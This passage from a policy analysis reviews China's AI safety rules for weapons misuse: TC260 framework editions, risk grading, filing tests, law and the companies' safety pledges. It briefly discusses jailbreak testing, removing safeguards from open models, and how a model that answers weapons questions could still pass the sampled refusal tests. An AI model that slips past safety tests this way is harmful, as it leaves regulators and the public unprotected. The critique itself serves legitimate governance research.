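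The third edition gives monitoring and emergency response more prominence. Under the general principle of "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control", TC260 calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to guard against abuse and malicious use. This principle dates from the second edition, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

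Wang Zhiwei, a division head at CAC's data and technology centre, told CCTV News that compliance testing still needed work. He said China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. If a regulator can't routinely examine training data and guardrails, it can't confirm that a developer has removed weapons material from the data or that its model will refuse to discuss any that remains.

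Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* describes a Chinese system that relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. It notes that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Outside testers can test a model's refusals, but this reveals little about its training data.

### Open and closed models

In the third edition, TC260 discusses open and closed models together in item 2.1.1(b), on unreliable safety mechanisms. As described earlier, it objects that users can remove or bypass the safeguards on open models, and that nobody can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because the developer alone designs their safeguards. It says the rules are opaque, outsiders struggle to audit them, users can't adjust them, and the safeguards are poor at distinguishing between situations.

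The last of these fairly describes what happens when a model refuses to help a vaccine researcher. For weapons, though, the faults of open models are more serious than those of closed ones. A closed model's bad filter may frustrate scientists or fail without anyone outside noticing, but the developer can correct it for every user at once. If an open model turns out to give real help with a pathogen, copies already downloaded will continue to do so.

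The first edition was more favourable to openness. In section 5.5, on supply chain security, TC260 proposed releasing AI technologies to the public under open-source terms. It warned that security flaws in a foundation model could pass to products built on it, but it didn't discuss people deliberately removing an open model's safeguards or suggest a separate test before a developer publishes a model's weights. Sheehan and Singer saw growing concern about the abuse of open-source models in the 2025 edition, and the 2026 item is consistent with that.

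The Chinese case for openness is partly about independence. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, complains that certain countries use "closed-source ecosystems", export restrictions and control of industry standards to hold back others' technology (HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises his article). A foreign company can cut off access to a closed service, but a model that Chinese firms have already downloaded will keep working. Xi Jinping also supports the policy. In July 2026 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

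Chinese developers also argue that open models help defenders, because security teams can inspect a model, modify it and run it on their own systems. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in after more restricted American models had proved less useful. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

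This argument works well for hacking but less well for biological weapons. A company that finds a flaw in its software can often fix it within days. An open model may help scientists design a vaccine, but testing, manufacturing and distributing the vaccine take much longer than releasing a pathogen. The independence argument applies to any weapon, but it doesn't make an open model any safer.

Chinese companies, as well as TC260, have made the case against unrestricted release. Moonshot said of Kimi K3.1 Pro that the company aims not to publish weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. In December 2026 DeepSeek went further and adopted a policy that ties the release of weights to a model's capability. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* reports that DeepSeek will freely publish the weights of a model that is weaker than the best open one, but will not publish those of a model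 at the global frontier unless it can show an adequate margin of safety.

The lower level is based on the reasoning that a weaker model gives people little they couldn't already download. This is sensible, but it assumes that the best open model is itself safe enough. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), DeepSeek compares models separately in each area of risk, including chemical and biological threats, and approves the release of weights separately from access through its own service.

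TC260 could turn a rule of this kind into a standard, but it has no agreed example to copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the European think tank CFG, looked at practice in China, the United States, Britain and elsewhere and found no commonly adopted standard for when to release advanced models openly. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that policy analysts thought a shift in Chinese regulation might be imminent as Chinese models caught up with the frontier.

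### Three dimensions and five grades

In section 5.1 of the first edition, TC260 already proposed grading AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and testing them according to their level of risk. It also proposed registering systems that reached a certain threshold of "computing and reasoning capacities" or were used in particular industries. Registered systems would need protection throughout their life, from design to maintenance. TC260 didn't specify the threshold or the industries.

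In 2025 it moved from grading systems to grading risks, as SESEC explains. The assessment has three dimensions:

- the application scenario, meaning where and for what people use the system;
- the level of intelligence (智能化水平);
- the scale of use.

The result is one of five grades: low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious. The release announcement described this work modestly, saying the second edition "researches and explores" (研究探索) risk grading, according to etnet 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】《人工智能安全治理框架》2.0版發布* (2025).

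The names of the top four grades closely resemble those that China uses for industrial accidents. Officials grade an accident afterward, by deaths, injuries and financial loss. Someone has to grade an AI risk beforehand, and there are no past cases of AI misuse for weapons of mass destruction from which to estimate the damage.

The third edition keeps the three dimensions, and TC260 says countermeasures should match the resulting grade. CCTV News reported that the new edition emphasizes this more than before. Neither the CCTV report nor SESEC's summary links specific duties to any of the five grades, so a developer whose model poses a "major" risk can't tell from them whether it must delay the release, bring in outside testers or only write a longer report.

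Those consequences will probably appear in other documents. The appendix on grading is only three pages long in Chinese, and its title describes it as a set of principles. In 2025, TC260 began drafting a national standard with "Classification and Grading Methods" in its title. OhmyNews describes a sequence that starts with the Framework and leads to national standards, then rules for each industry, and finally companies' grading of their own systems. If that is correct, a hospital and a chemical plant may eventually have different rules for the same grade.

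### Grading two systems

A general open-weight model that millions of people use can explain a good deal of published biology to anyone. A biological design tool that a single laboratory uses to propose new proteins is useless to most people, but an expert could misuse it to design a toxin.

Scale is the easy dimension to grade, with the general model at the top and the design tool at the bottom. Grading by scale is reasonable for harms that grow with the number of users, such as false information, but less reasonable for weapons, where one user may be enough. Having more users does make it more likely that one of them is malicious, but scale is a poor measure of how much harm that person could do.

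The design tool has a clear application scenario in a sensitive field. The general model has no single scenario, because the same weights may run a homework helper and a laboratory assistant, and whoever publishes them can't know all the uses in advance. The planned standard would grade AI applications, so the general model may not be graded until someone builds an application with it, when the weights are already public.

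The protein design tool's "level of intelligence" depends on what the phrase means. The tool ranks low if it means general reasoning and the ability to act alone, because the tool can't hold a conversation or plan an experiment. But it may rank very high on task performance, since it could outperform any human at designing proteins.

Made-up scores from 1 to 5, matching the five grades, show how much these choices matter.

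| | General open-weight model | Biological design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | 2 | 5 |
| Level of intelligence | 4 | 2 |
| Scale of use | 5 | 1 |
| Grade from the average, rounded | 4 (major) | 3 (considerable) |
| Grade from the highest score | 5 (extremely serious) | 5 (extremely serious) |

If the scores are averaged, the design tool is graded one level below the general model. If the assessor takes "intelligence" to mean performance and raises the tool's score on it from 2 to 5, the tool's average rises to 3.7 and both systems are "major". If the grade is set by the highest score, both are "extremely serious" even with the tool's original 2, and so is any harmless app with enough users. SESEC's summary doesn't give a rule for combining the dimensions, so, going by that summary, the drafters of the standard or the company doing the grading would have to choose one.

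None of the three dimensions directly measures how bad the worst outcome would be, or how much uplift a system gives an attacker. The scenario comes closest, since a system used in a pathogen laboratory is more worrying than one used in a call centre. But it describes the system's intended setting, and a person who misuses a general model to plan an attack is acting outside any scenario its developer declared.

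Chinese researchers have proposed other methods that would handle the design tool better. Jia Kun, Zhang Yuxin and colleagues (2026), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, call existing schemes for grading language model risks fragmented. They analyse real safety cases with both AI and human experts, and sort the risks into high, medium and low using a modified version of DREAD, a method from software security. In its original form, DREAD scores a threat on how much damage it could do, how easily an attacker could carry it out and repeat it, how many people it would affect, and how easy the weakness is to find. Because damage is scored separately, a tool with only one user could still get a high damage score.

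## Do China's binding rules cover weapons knowledge?

China's binding AI rules cover weapons knowledge only indirectly. The 2023 generative AI rules, known as the Interim Measures, do not mention nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In February 2024, TC260 named biological and chemical weapons in the technical document that providers used for their security assessments. It removed the sentence naming these weapons when it turned that document into a national standard a year later.

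The 2023 rules contain one duty that would apply if a provider discovered a user making a weapon illegally. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers a user doing something illegal has to warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report to the authorities. Making a nerve agent is a crime in China, so a provider that discovered a user doing this would have to report them. But the duty starts only when the provider finds out. The rules don't require providers to look for weapons work, or to test beforehand whether their models could help with it.

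### Who has to file, and how

In practice, the services that must file include publicly available chatbots and image generators, according to AI Safety in China. An app that merely calls a model someone else has already filed needs only to register with the regulator's local office, which is a lighter procedure.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) added 133 generative AI services in September and October 2026 to its national register, which listed 1,245 by the end of October, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Three of the new services run on mobile phones and one imitates human interaction. Local offices registered 224 apps in the same period. As ABC Color points out, these figures count services, so they don't show how many models or companies have gone through registration.

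A new service goes through roughly these steps:

1. The provider assesses its training data, its model and its safety measures, or hires an outside firm to do so. Part of this is a test with a "question bank", a stock of questions meant to provoke bad answers.
2. It writes a report. If it did the assessment itself, the people in charge of the company, of the assessment and of its legal side all have to sign.
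3. It applies through the local office and lets regulators use the model before launch, so that they can check its performance.
4. The provincial and national authorities both have to approve.
5. CAC publishes the filing, and the provider displays the model's name and filing number where users can see them.

The content of the first two steps came from TC260-003, which SESEC describes as the standard for the security assessment under Article 17 of the 2023 rules. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

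Under TC260-003, a provider that failed an item in its own assessment did not automatically fail the filing. It had to explain the failure and either prove that another measure worked as well or give a plan for meeting the requirement later. The assessment report would then conclude that the service met the requirements "partially", and the regulators would decide how to respond.

The main consequence of failing a test is probably delay, because a provider can't lawfully launch without approval. Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while CAC finished the rules, and released several major products once the rules took effect that August, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper. Those companies were waiting for the rules and hadn't failed a test, but their wait shows that the regulator can keep products off the market.

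Regulators also act against services already running. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses in AI applications, CAC dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

### What the tests ask about

TC260 lists 31 risks that the question bank must cover. The list is almost identical in TC260-003 and its successor, the recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates that standard. In the table, the minimum number of questions for each group is the number of risks in the group multiplied by the quota for each risk.

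| Group of risks | Risks | Minimum questions | Entries that might cover weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | "Endangering national security"; "promotion of terrorism or extremism"; other content that laws prohibit |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | None |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | None |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 140 | Endangering another person's physical health |
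| Unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine | 2 | 40 | None |

None of the 31 entries mentions a weapon. "Promotion of terrorism" fits a text that praises an attack better than one that explains how to culture a pathogen. A question about nerve agents fits most naturally under national security, and a regulator would probably accept it there. The minimums for each entry add up to 1,130 questions, but the whole bank must have at least 2,000. A provider can use the remaining 870 or more for questions about weapons or for other topics, such as discrimination.

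A dangerous model could pass even if the provider did include questions about weapons. A tester draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. Suppose 50 of the bank's 2,000 questions are requests for help with a weapon, and the model gives good instructions for all 50 but answers everything else safely. A sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of the weapons questions, so the model will score about 97.5%, well above the 90% pass mark.

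A second test measures refusals. The provider compiles at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, tests it on at least 300 of them, and needs a refusal rate of 95%. The model can therefore answer 15 of 300 questions and still pass. If 20 of the 500 questions concern weapons, a sample of 300 would include about 12 of them, so a model that answered every weapons question and refused the rest would usually pass.

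An average of this kind is reasonable for insults or copyright, where each bad answer does a little harm, but not for weapons, where one useful answer to someone able to act on it could matter more than the other 999. A separate pass mark for the most serious questions would fix this, but neither document has one.

The duty to refuse is also narrow. In both versions, providers must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to draw out illegal content, and must answer all others. A direct request for a chemical weapon recipe would surely meet that test, but a question about growing a particular bacterium more efficiently would not, though it may be more useful to someone with a laboratory. A provider that refuses such questions out of caution technically departs from the standard, although regulators are unlikely to object.

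The rules treat training data similarly. Providers must filter out "illegal and unhealthy information", which in these documents mainly means the first 29 of the 31 risks. A virology paper contains none of these, so the filter would not catch it. The standard that providers use for filing therefore has no equivalent to the Framework's advice to exclude sensitive weapons data.

Regulators can ask a model any question when they test it before launch, and some may well ask about weapons. Chinese testers have considered such questions. AI Safety in China reports that the AI Industry Alliance and CAICT started a safety benchmark in April 2024 with some questions on breaking the law, including ones about hazardous chemicals. But that benchmark was a separate project and not a condition of filing.

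### The sentence that disappeared

Seven months before the first edition of the Framework, TC260-003 said in chapter 4 that providers should focus on risks such as AI being "used to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons". It left out nuclear weapons and missiles, which are in the Framework's list.

TC260's document does not make clear whether weapons are among its "long-term risks". In one sentence, TC260 asks providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to focus on malware and weapons. "Long-term" may describe all of these or only the first. AI Safety in China counts weapons among the long-term risks.

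The sentence was worded as a requirement but had little practical force. CSET's translation uses "shall", which TC260 uses for requirements, rather than "should", which it uses for recommendations. However, the assessment that providers had to submit covered only chapters 5 to 8. Providers had nothing to measure, record or report under chapter 4, so a regulator would have found it hard to show that anyone had broken the requirement.

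GB/T 45654-2025 has no such sentence. TC260 dropped the whole chapter of general provisions, including the remarks on deception and self-copying, so the new text goes straight from definitions to training data. The list of 31 risks was a binding part of the technical document but is now an appendix "for reference". The list still matters, because the 90% pass mark in the body of the standard refers to it.

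TC260 more likely dropped the sentence because of the new standard's format than because it had stopped worrying about weapons. It issued the standard in April 2025 and published a longer warning about weapons in the Framework that September. The standard pairs its requirements with a way of checking them and an expected result, and an instruction to "focus on" a risk doesn't fit that pattern. TC260 could have replaced the instruction with a proper test, but chose not to.

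The translators' notes point to another reason. The Chinese word 安全 can mean "safety" or "security", and CSET mostly chose "safety" for this standard because its drafters were concerned mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with deliberate abuse. A terrorist using a chatbot to help build a weapon is deliberate abuse, so it was always peripheral to the standard's purpose.

Although the standard is only recommended, its introduction links it to filing and registration, so a provider that wants approval has good reason to follow it. But CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce its stricter measures when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. If CSET is right, adding weapons to the list would help only if regulators also checked the results.

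### Models outside the filing system

Because the 2023 rules cover only services offered to the public, a pharmaceutical firm can run a model in its own laboratories without filing anything. That limit is sensible for a rule about public opinion, but it leaves out in-house use by trained scientists, who are among the people best able to misuse a model.

Biological design tools probably fall outside the filing requirement as well. A program that proposes proteins to a few hundred specialists generates content of a kind, but it can hardly sway public opinion or mobilise anyone. The filing test therefore covers popular systems and can miss specialised ones, a weakness it shares with the Framework's grading by scale of use.

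Releasing a model's weights doesn't seem to trigger filing by itself. The 2025 standard defines a generative AI service as using the technology to provide content to the public, and a provider as someone who does so through an interactive interface, a programmable interface "etc." A file of weights produces no content until somebody runs it, so a developer that only published weights would have a good case that it provided no service, though the "etc." leaves a regulator some room to argue otherwise.

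For a while, TC260 also controlled open models through the services built on them. TC260-003 required anyone building a service on another company's foundation model (a general model that others adapt) to choose one that was already on file. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* read this as a ban on services that used unregistered American open-source models, and expected it to hurt the many Chinese start-ups then relying on Meta's Llama 2. The rule gave developers of open models a reason to file, since otherwise nobody could lawfully build a public service in China on their work. The 2025 standard does not include this requirement.

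Many Chinese developers of open-weight models also run a public chatbot, which has to go through filing. The filing tests also provide some evidence about the downloadable version, because TC260 sensibly applies the 90% pass mark to the model's raw output, before any outside filtering. But the results don't hold for modified copies, and the 2023 rules don't apply to users abroad.

The 2025 standard is stricter about models that run on a phone. The user has to activate the service through an official channel, and the device has to screen answers, keep safety logs and receive updated keyword lists whenever it's online. These measures work because the provider, unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, still controls the software around the model.

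### Newer rules and drafts

Several later instruments could have added a duty concerning weapons. One was an article on AI that the legislature added to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, in force since 1 January 2026. It commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and assessment, but places no specific testing duty on developers.

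In May 2026 CAC issued a policy on AI agents with the economic planning agency and the industry ministry. Reuters' account in The Standard is mainly about agents that go wrong. Developers must improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and guard against poisoned data and manipulated algorithms. Users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say. Reuters mentions no measure against a user who wants help with a weapon, and giving users the final say would not prevent that misuse.

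China is also drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. This standard is the most promising place to require testing for weapons misuse because it would be binding, unlike GB/T 45654. The policy issued in May suggests that the standard's drafters will be more concerned with losing control of agents than with weapons. An agent that refused to order certain chemicals or DNA sequences would serve both aims, so a weapons rule would fit in the standard.

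The industry ministry's new safety benchmark seems to follow the older list. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a research centre under the ministry began recruiting companies and experts for the benchmark in July 2026. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's appendix, and the same centre helped to draft GB/T 45654, so the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If the ministry has adopted the list unchanged, its benchmark will have no category for weapons either.

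The benchmark's method may still be useful because the ministry's centre plans to include "jailbreak" attacks, in which a tester words a request to get round a model's safeguards. Someone seeking a weapon would probably do the same after a first refusal. The tests for filing, which count how often a model refuses questions from a prepared bank, are easier to pass.

The further standards TC260 plans don't clearly cover weapons knowledge. *AI Safety in China*'s summary of the January 2025 draft list highlights standards on loss of control and on misuse for cyberattacks, but none on biological or chemical weapons.

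In November 2026 the National Data Administration asked for comments on a draft that would bar AI companies from generating content that laws and regulations forbid, including content that endangers national security, according to etnet 經濟通. Companies would be liable for the harm, but one that had obeyed the law and taken "reasonable and necessary" measures could cite this as grounds for reducing or escaping liability. If regulators came to see testing models on weapons questions as reasonable and necessary, the draft would give developers a legal incentive to do it.

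A general AI law could settle this question, but China has been promising one for years. The State Council listed it as "under preparation" in May 2024. *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (Cao and Jiang, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the legislature's standing committee planned only "further research" on AI legislation. Two months later the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, but there was no AI law among the 14 draft laws it planned to submit that year, as translated in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). China still had no national AI law in early November, when the planning agency again promised faster work, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

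### Criminal law and export controls

General law already forbids the weapons themselves, and it applies whether or not a person uses AI. The Biosecurity Law bans developing, making, acquiring or holding biological weapons. The Criminal Law makes it an offence to illegally make, trade, transport or store poisonous or radioactive substances or pathogens in a way that endangers public safety, or to prepare for terrorism.

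The chatbot's developer is much harder to hold criminally liable. Teaching criminal methods is an offence only if it is intentional, and giving technical support to someone's online crime is an offence only if the provider knows that the other person is committing a crime. A company whose general-purpose model answers a stranger's question will normally lack both that intent and that knowledge.

A closer fit is the offence a network service provider commits if it neglects its security duties, refuses to correct the fault when a regulator orders it to, and serious consequences follow, such as the wide spread of illegal information. The duties must come from a law or an administrative regulation, and the 2023 rules rank below both. No law or administrative regulation requires a weapons test, so a company could hardly commit this crime by failing to run one. It might commit the crime if it ignored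 a regulator's order to stop a service from giving out prohibited material.

Export control law is broader because it covers technology, services and technical data as well as goods. Under its catch-all clause, exporters need a licence even for an unlisted item if they know, or should know, that the buyer may use it for weapons of mass destruction or their means of delivery. A Chinese company that adapted an AI model for a foreign missile programme would almost certainly fall under this clause.

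By contrast, a developer that publishes weights for anyone to download has no particular buyer to ask about, and the possibility that some unknown person might misuse a general model is probably too remote to count as something the developer "should know". That argument would be weaker if the developer's own tests had shown that its model gave real help with a pathogen. This gives companies an incentive not to run such tests, because they can then more easily say they didn't know. A user inside China who downloads a model from a Chinese company isn't normally party to an export.

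## What did Chinese companies promise in December 2024, and what have they shown since?

No Chinese law requires developers to test whether their AI models could help someone make a weapon, so such testing is largely voluntary. In December 2024, 17 companies signed the AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to have experts test their models before each release. The commitments don't mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or describe any risk as "severe" or "catastrophic".

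### What the companies promised

The China AI Industry Alliance published six commitments. The companies promise to:

1. Put a named leader in charge of AI safety, set up specialist teams, define "realistic safety risk baselines", take "appropriate safety measures" when they release open-source models, and manage risks from development through to use.
2. Have red-teaming experts test each model before its release or update. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
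3. Protect training data from "poisoning" (deliberate corruption by an attacker), and keep business secrets and users' private data from leaking.
4. Monitor the hardware and software that run their AI systems, try regularly to break into them, and have a procedure for incidents.
5. Disclose their safety measures, and tell the public what each model can do, where its limits lie and what risks it may carry.
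6. Research the risks of frontier applications, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and share the findings.

The promises on risk management, testing and transparency are broad enough to cover weapons. For example, a red team could ask a model about nerve agents and the company could publish the result. But the sectors listed under testing are ones where people mostly worry about wrong answers, such as a bad diagnosis or faulty legal advice, while the danger with weapons comes from correct answers. The promise on data is about protecting a company's data from outsiders. It doesn't include removing dangerous knowledge, which TC260 had advised three months earlier in the Framework.

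Companies choose their own risk baselines. A developer could set one for weapons, such as a score on a biology test above which it would add safeguards, but it doesn't have to. The word "realistic" may also overstate how demanding the baselines are. The July 2025 revision of the pledge has almost the same English sentence, but the Chinese phrase is closer to "meeting practical needs" (符合实际需求).

CAICT, which drafted the Commitments, knew about the weapons risk. In the same month, it warned in a guide for industry, *人工智能风险治理报告（2024年）* (2024), that people could misuse AI's capabilities relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and threaten all of humanity. As an example, it wrote that OpenAI had admitted to the "highest level" of risk from its o1 model on questions about CBRN weapons. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*,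 gives OpenAI's rating as "medium". Both could be right if "medium" was the highest rating OpenAI had given any model by then.

The CAICT guide also advises companies to postpone or cancel a deployment if a high-priority risk would have a large effect and they can't reduce it soon. After taking precautions, a company should decide whether to go ahead by comparing the remaining risk with the level it is prepared to accept. CAICT left both the weapons risk and the advice on postponing or cancelling deployment out of the Commitments.

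Singer suggests that the rule is missing because the government wanted to show that it supported AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and fixed red lines might have looked too restrictive. It is probably also easier to get 17 competitors to sign a text that requires little beyond what they already do.

### Does "safety" here mean political safety?

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Western readers have misunderstood the pledge. On this reading, a Chinese company that promises "red-teaming" means the tests it must pass for filing, which put political content first. Ten of the 17 signatories had input into the national standard that sets out those tests, and drafts had circulated since February 2024, so the companies knew what the term meant to the regulator.

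The sample questions that the China Media Project examined support this. A body that helped draft the standard also helped write the questions, and sellers marketed them as a supplement to the standard. Under these questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible "terrorism and extremism". Terrorism and extremism is one of the few categories in the standard under which a tester might have put a question about weapons.

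The argument probably goes too far if it means the Commitments are only about censorship. The text doesn't mention socialist values, and several of its clauses concern ordinary security work, such as penetration testing. CAICT's guide from the same month shows that the drafters were considering weapons and loss of control as well as content.

The China Media Project has a strong case on testing, though. A signatory with a public chatbot could reasonably claim to have kept its promise to test by running the filing tests, which it can pass without asking the chatbot any questions about pathogens or nerve agents (see the previous section).

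### Who signed

The first signatories include most of the large Chinese developers. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Ant Group and ByteDance's subsidiary Volcano Engine signed, as did four start-ups that build large language models: DeepSeek, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. The other seven were SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm, the security firm 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI company. An English translation of the list is based on the companies' legal names, so DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu".

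Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is the most notable absentee. Two other start-ups, Baichuan and ModelBest, are also missing. The heads of all three companies had talked about AI safety at a Beijing conference that June, according to AI Safety in China. Baichuan's chief executive compared advanced AI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction. The list doesn't show whether the companies refused to sign or nobody asked them.

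By January 2026, 22 companies had signed, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* (2026). CAICT gives only the total, so Moonshot could be one of the five newcomers.

### What the Seoul commitments ask for

Seven months before the Chinese pledge, 16 companies from several countries made a similar one at the AI summit in Seoul. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. Such a framework is a frontier policy, meaning a developer's published rules for testing its most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results.

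Each Seoul signatory has to state the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it chose them and give specific examples. It must also check how close its models are to those thresholds and set out what it will do if a model reaches one. If it can't bring the risk back below the threshold, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Singer found identical language in parts of the Chinese and Seoul texts and concluded that the Chinese drafters were probably inspired by Seoul. He notes that China often starts a domestic version of an international initiative before joining the original, so that officials can trace the idea to Chinese roots.

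| | Seoul, May 2024 | The Commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility inside the company | Assigned roles and enough resources | A named leader and specialist teams |
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" | Red-teaming before each release or update; no mention of outside testers |
| Risk limits | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" baselines that the company defines |
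| If a model exceeds the limit | A set process and, in the extreme, no development or deployment | "Processes and measures" for mitigation; no promise to stop |
| Publication | A safety framework by the summit in France | Safety measures and model risks; no required document or deadline |
| Information for governments | More detail than the public receives, as appropriate | General "oversight of all stakeholders" |
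| Unreleased model weights | Protection against theft and insiders | General infrastructure security |
| Open-source release | No separate clause | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Training data | No separate clause | Protection against poisoning and leaks |
| Nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | Not named | Not named |

The Seoul text doesn't name weapons either, so their absence from the Chinese text is less significant. But a Seoul signatory would find it hard to ignore them, because it has to give examples of intolerable risk, and its thresholds should be consistent with the international agreements its home government has joined. China belongs to both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a Chinese developer could hardly write a credible list of intolerable risks that left out biological and chemical weapons.

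Singer describes both groups of companies as promising red-teaming to identify "severe threats". That is accurate for the Seoul commitments, but the Chinese clause commits companies only to rigorous testing, without specifying what testers should look for.

A developer might find shortly before launch that its new model can guide a trained biologist through the hardest steps of making a pathogen. Under the Commitments, the company should already have a team to assess the finding and a process for reducing the risk. But it could add a filter that works poorly, publish the model's weights with a warning, and still claim to have kept every promise. A Seoul signatory would have to withhold the model if the remaining risk exceeded its threshold.

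The Chinese pledge is better than the Seoul text in one respect, because it refers to open-source releases, which matters because several signatories publish their models' weights. The pledge's word "appropriate" is weak, but the Seoul text has no separate clause on open-source releases.

### The Chinese companies that signed at Seoul

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. The organisers had approached others before the summit, and Singer thinks their absence didn't necessarily reflect a lack of interest. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. The summit in France began three days later, so the two Chinese companies had little time to publish a safety framework by the deadline.

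Those additions brought the total to 20, and CAICT gives the same number for September 2025, so it seems that no other Chinese company joined in the seven months after the summit. The three Chinese companies that signed the Commitments were also original signatories of the Chinese pledge. The other 14 original signatories had not promised to set thresholds or stop a release.

Sources disagree about whether Zhipu published a framework. In October 2025, AI Frontiers wrote that none of the Chinese companies that signed at Seoul had fulfilled their commitments. A month later, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, recorded Zhipu's framework as published, with implementation in progress (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2025). It also listed DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud as not having signed.

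Zhipu may have published something between the two dates, or the institute may have accepted a document that AI Frontiers considered inadequate. A separate comparison, Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), lists the title and date of a frontier policy for each of five Western companies but none for Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. This makes it doubtful that Zhipu had the kind of full policy the Seoul text describes, with thresholds and a procedure for stopping. The institute did not rate MiniMax or 01.AI, so the AI Frontiers verdict is the only one for those two companies.

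Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI weren't the only companies to fall short. AI Frontiers calls compliance with the Seoul commitments "patchy" around the world.

### The July 2025 revision

CAICT announced a revised pledge at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, together with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and another state research institute. They presented it under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions that began work in February 2025. Secrss published the full text in Chinese and English.

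The first five commitments are almost unchanged. In a new seventh commitment, on international cooperation, companies promise to share their experience of identifying, assessing and controlling risks. The important change for weapons is in the sixth commitment. The 2024 version covered bias, discrimination and uncontrollable behaviour in agents and robots. The revised version drops those examples and commits companies to assessing how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and preventing its abuse in "high-risk scenarios" (高危场景).

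This clause could easily cover weapons of mass destruction, but also fraud or cyberattacks, because it doesn't mention any scenario. It includes no threshold, deadline or promise to withhold a dangerous model.

The network's founding document goes further. According to AI Frontiers, it calls for cooperation to stop terrorist organisations misusing AI and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic risks. Both ideas could have been included in the revised pledge. At the time of that report, the network had no dedicated staff or budget, so it could not check what companies did.

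Accounts conflict over who signed the revision. AI Frontiers describes a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent". A reader commented under the article that this was highly misleading, because the July text was a plan for future work that companies had not yet had a chance to sign. The reader added that DeepSeek was among the companies that had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original pledge.

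The text supports the first part of the comment. It attributes the launch of the revision to "members" of the network, and Secrss names research institutions as the revision's presenters but lists no companies. The absence of DeepSeek's name is therefore weak evidence that the company was backing away from its promises. Whether DeepSeek took part in the disclosure is harder to judge, because CAICT's published account gives the number of companies without naming them.

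Even a vague pledge could matter later if regulators build on it. Singer points out that the same alliance drew up recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that these became the basis of China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If regulators use the Commitments in the same way, they will start with a clause that mentions high-risk abuse but doesn't define it or set a test for it.

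### What the companies disclosed

The promises had no timetable when the companies signed them in December 2024, according to AI Safety in China. The main follow-up came in July 2025, when 18 companies described what they had done. Only 17 had signed at first, so at least one of the 18 must have joined later.

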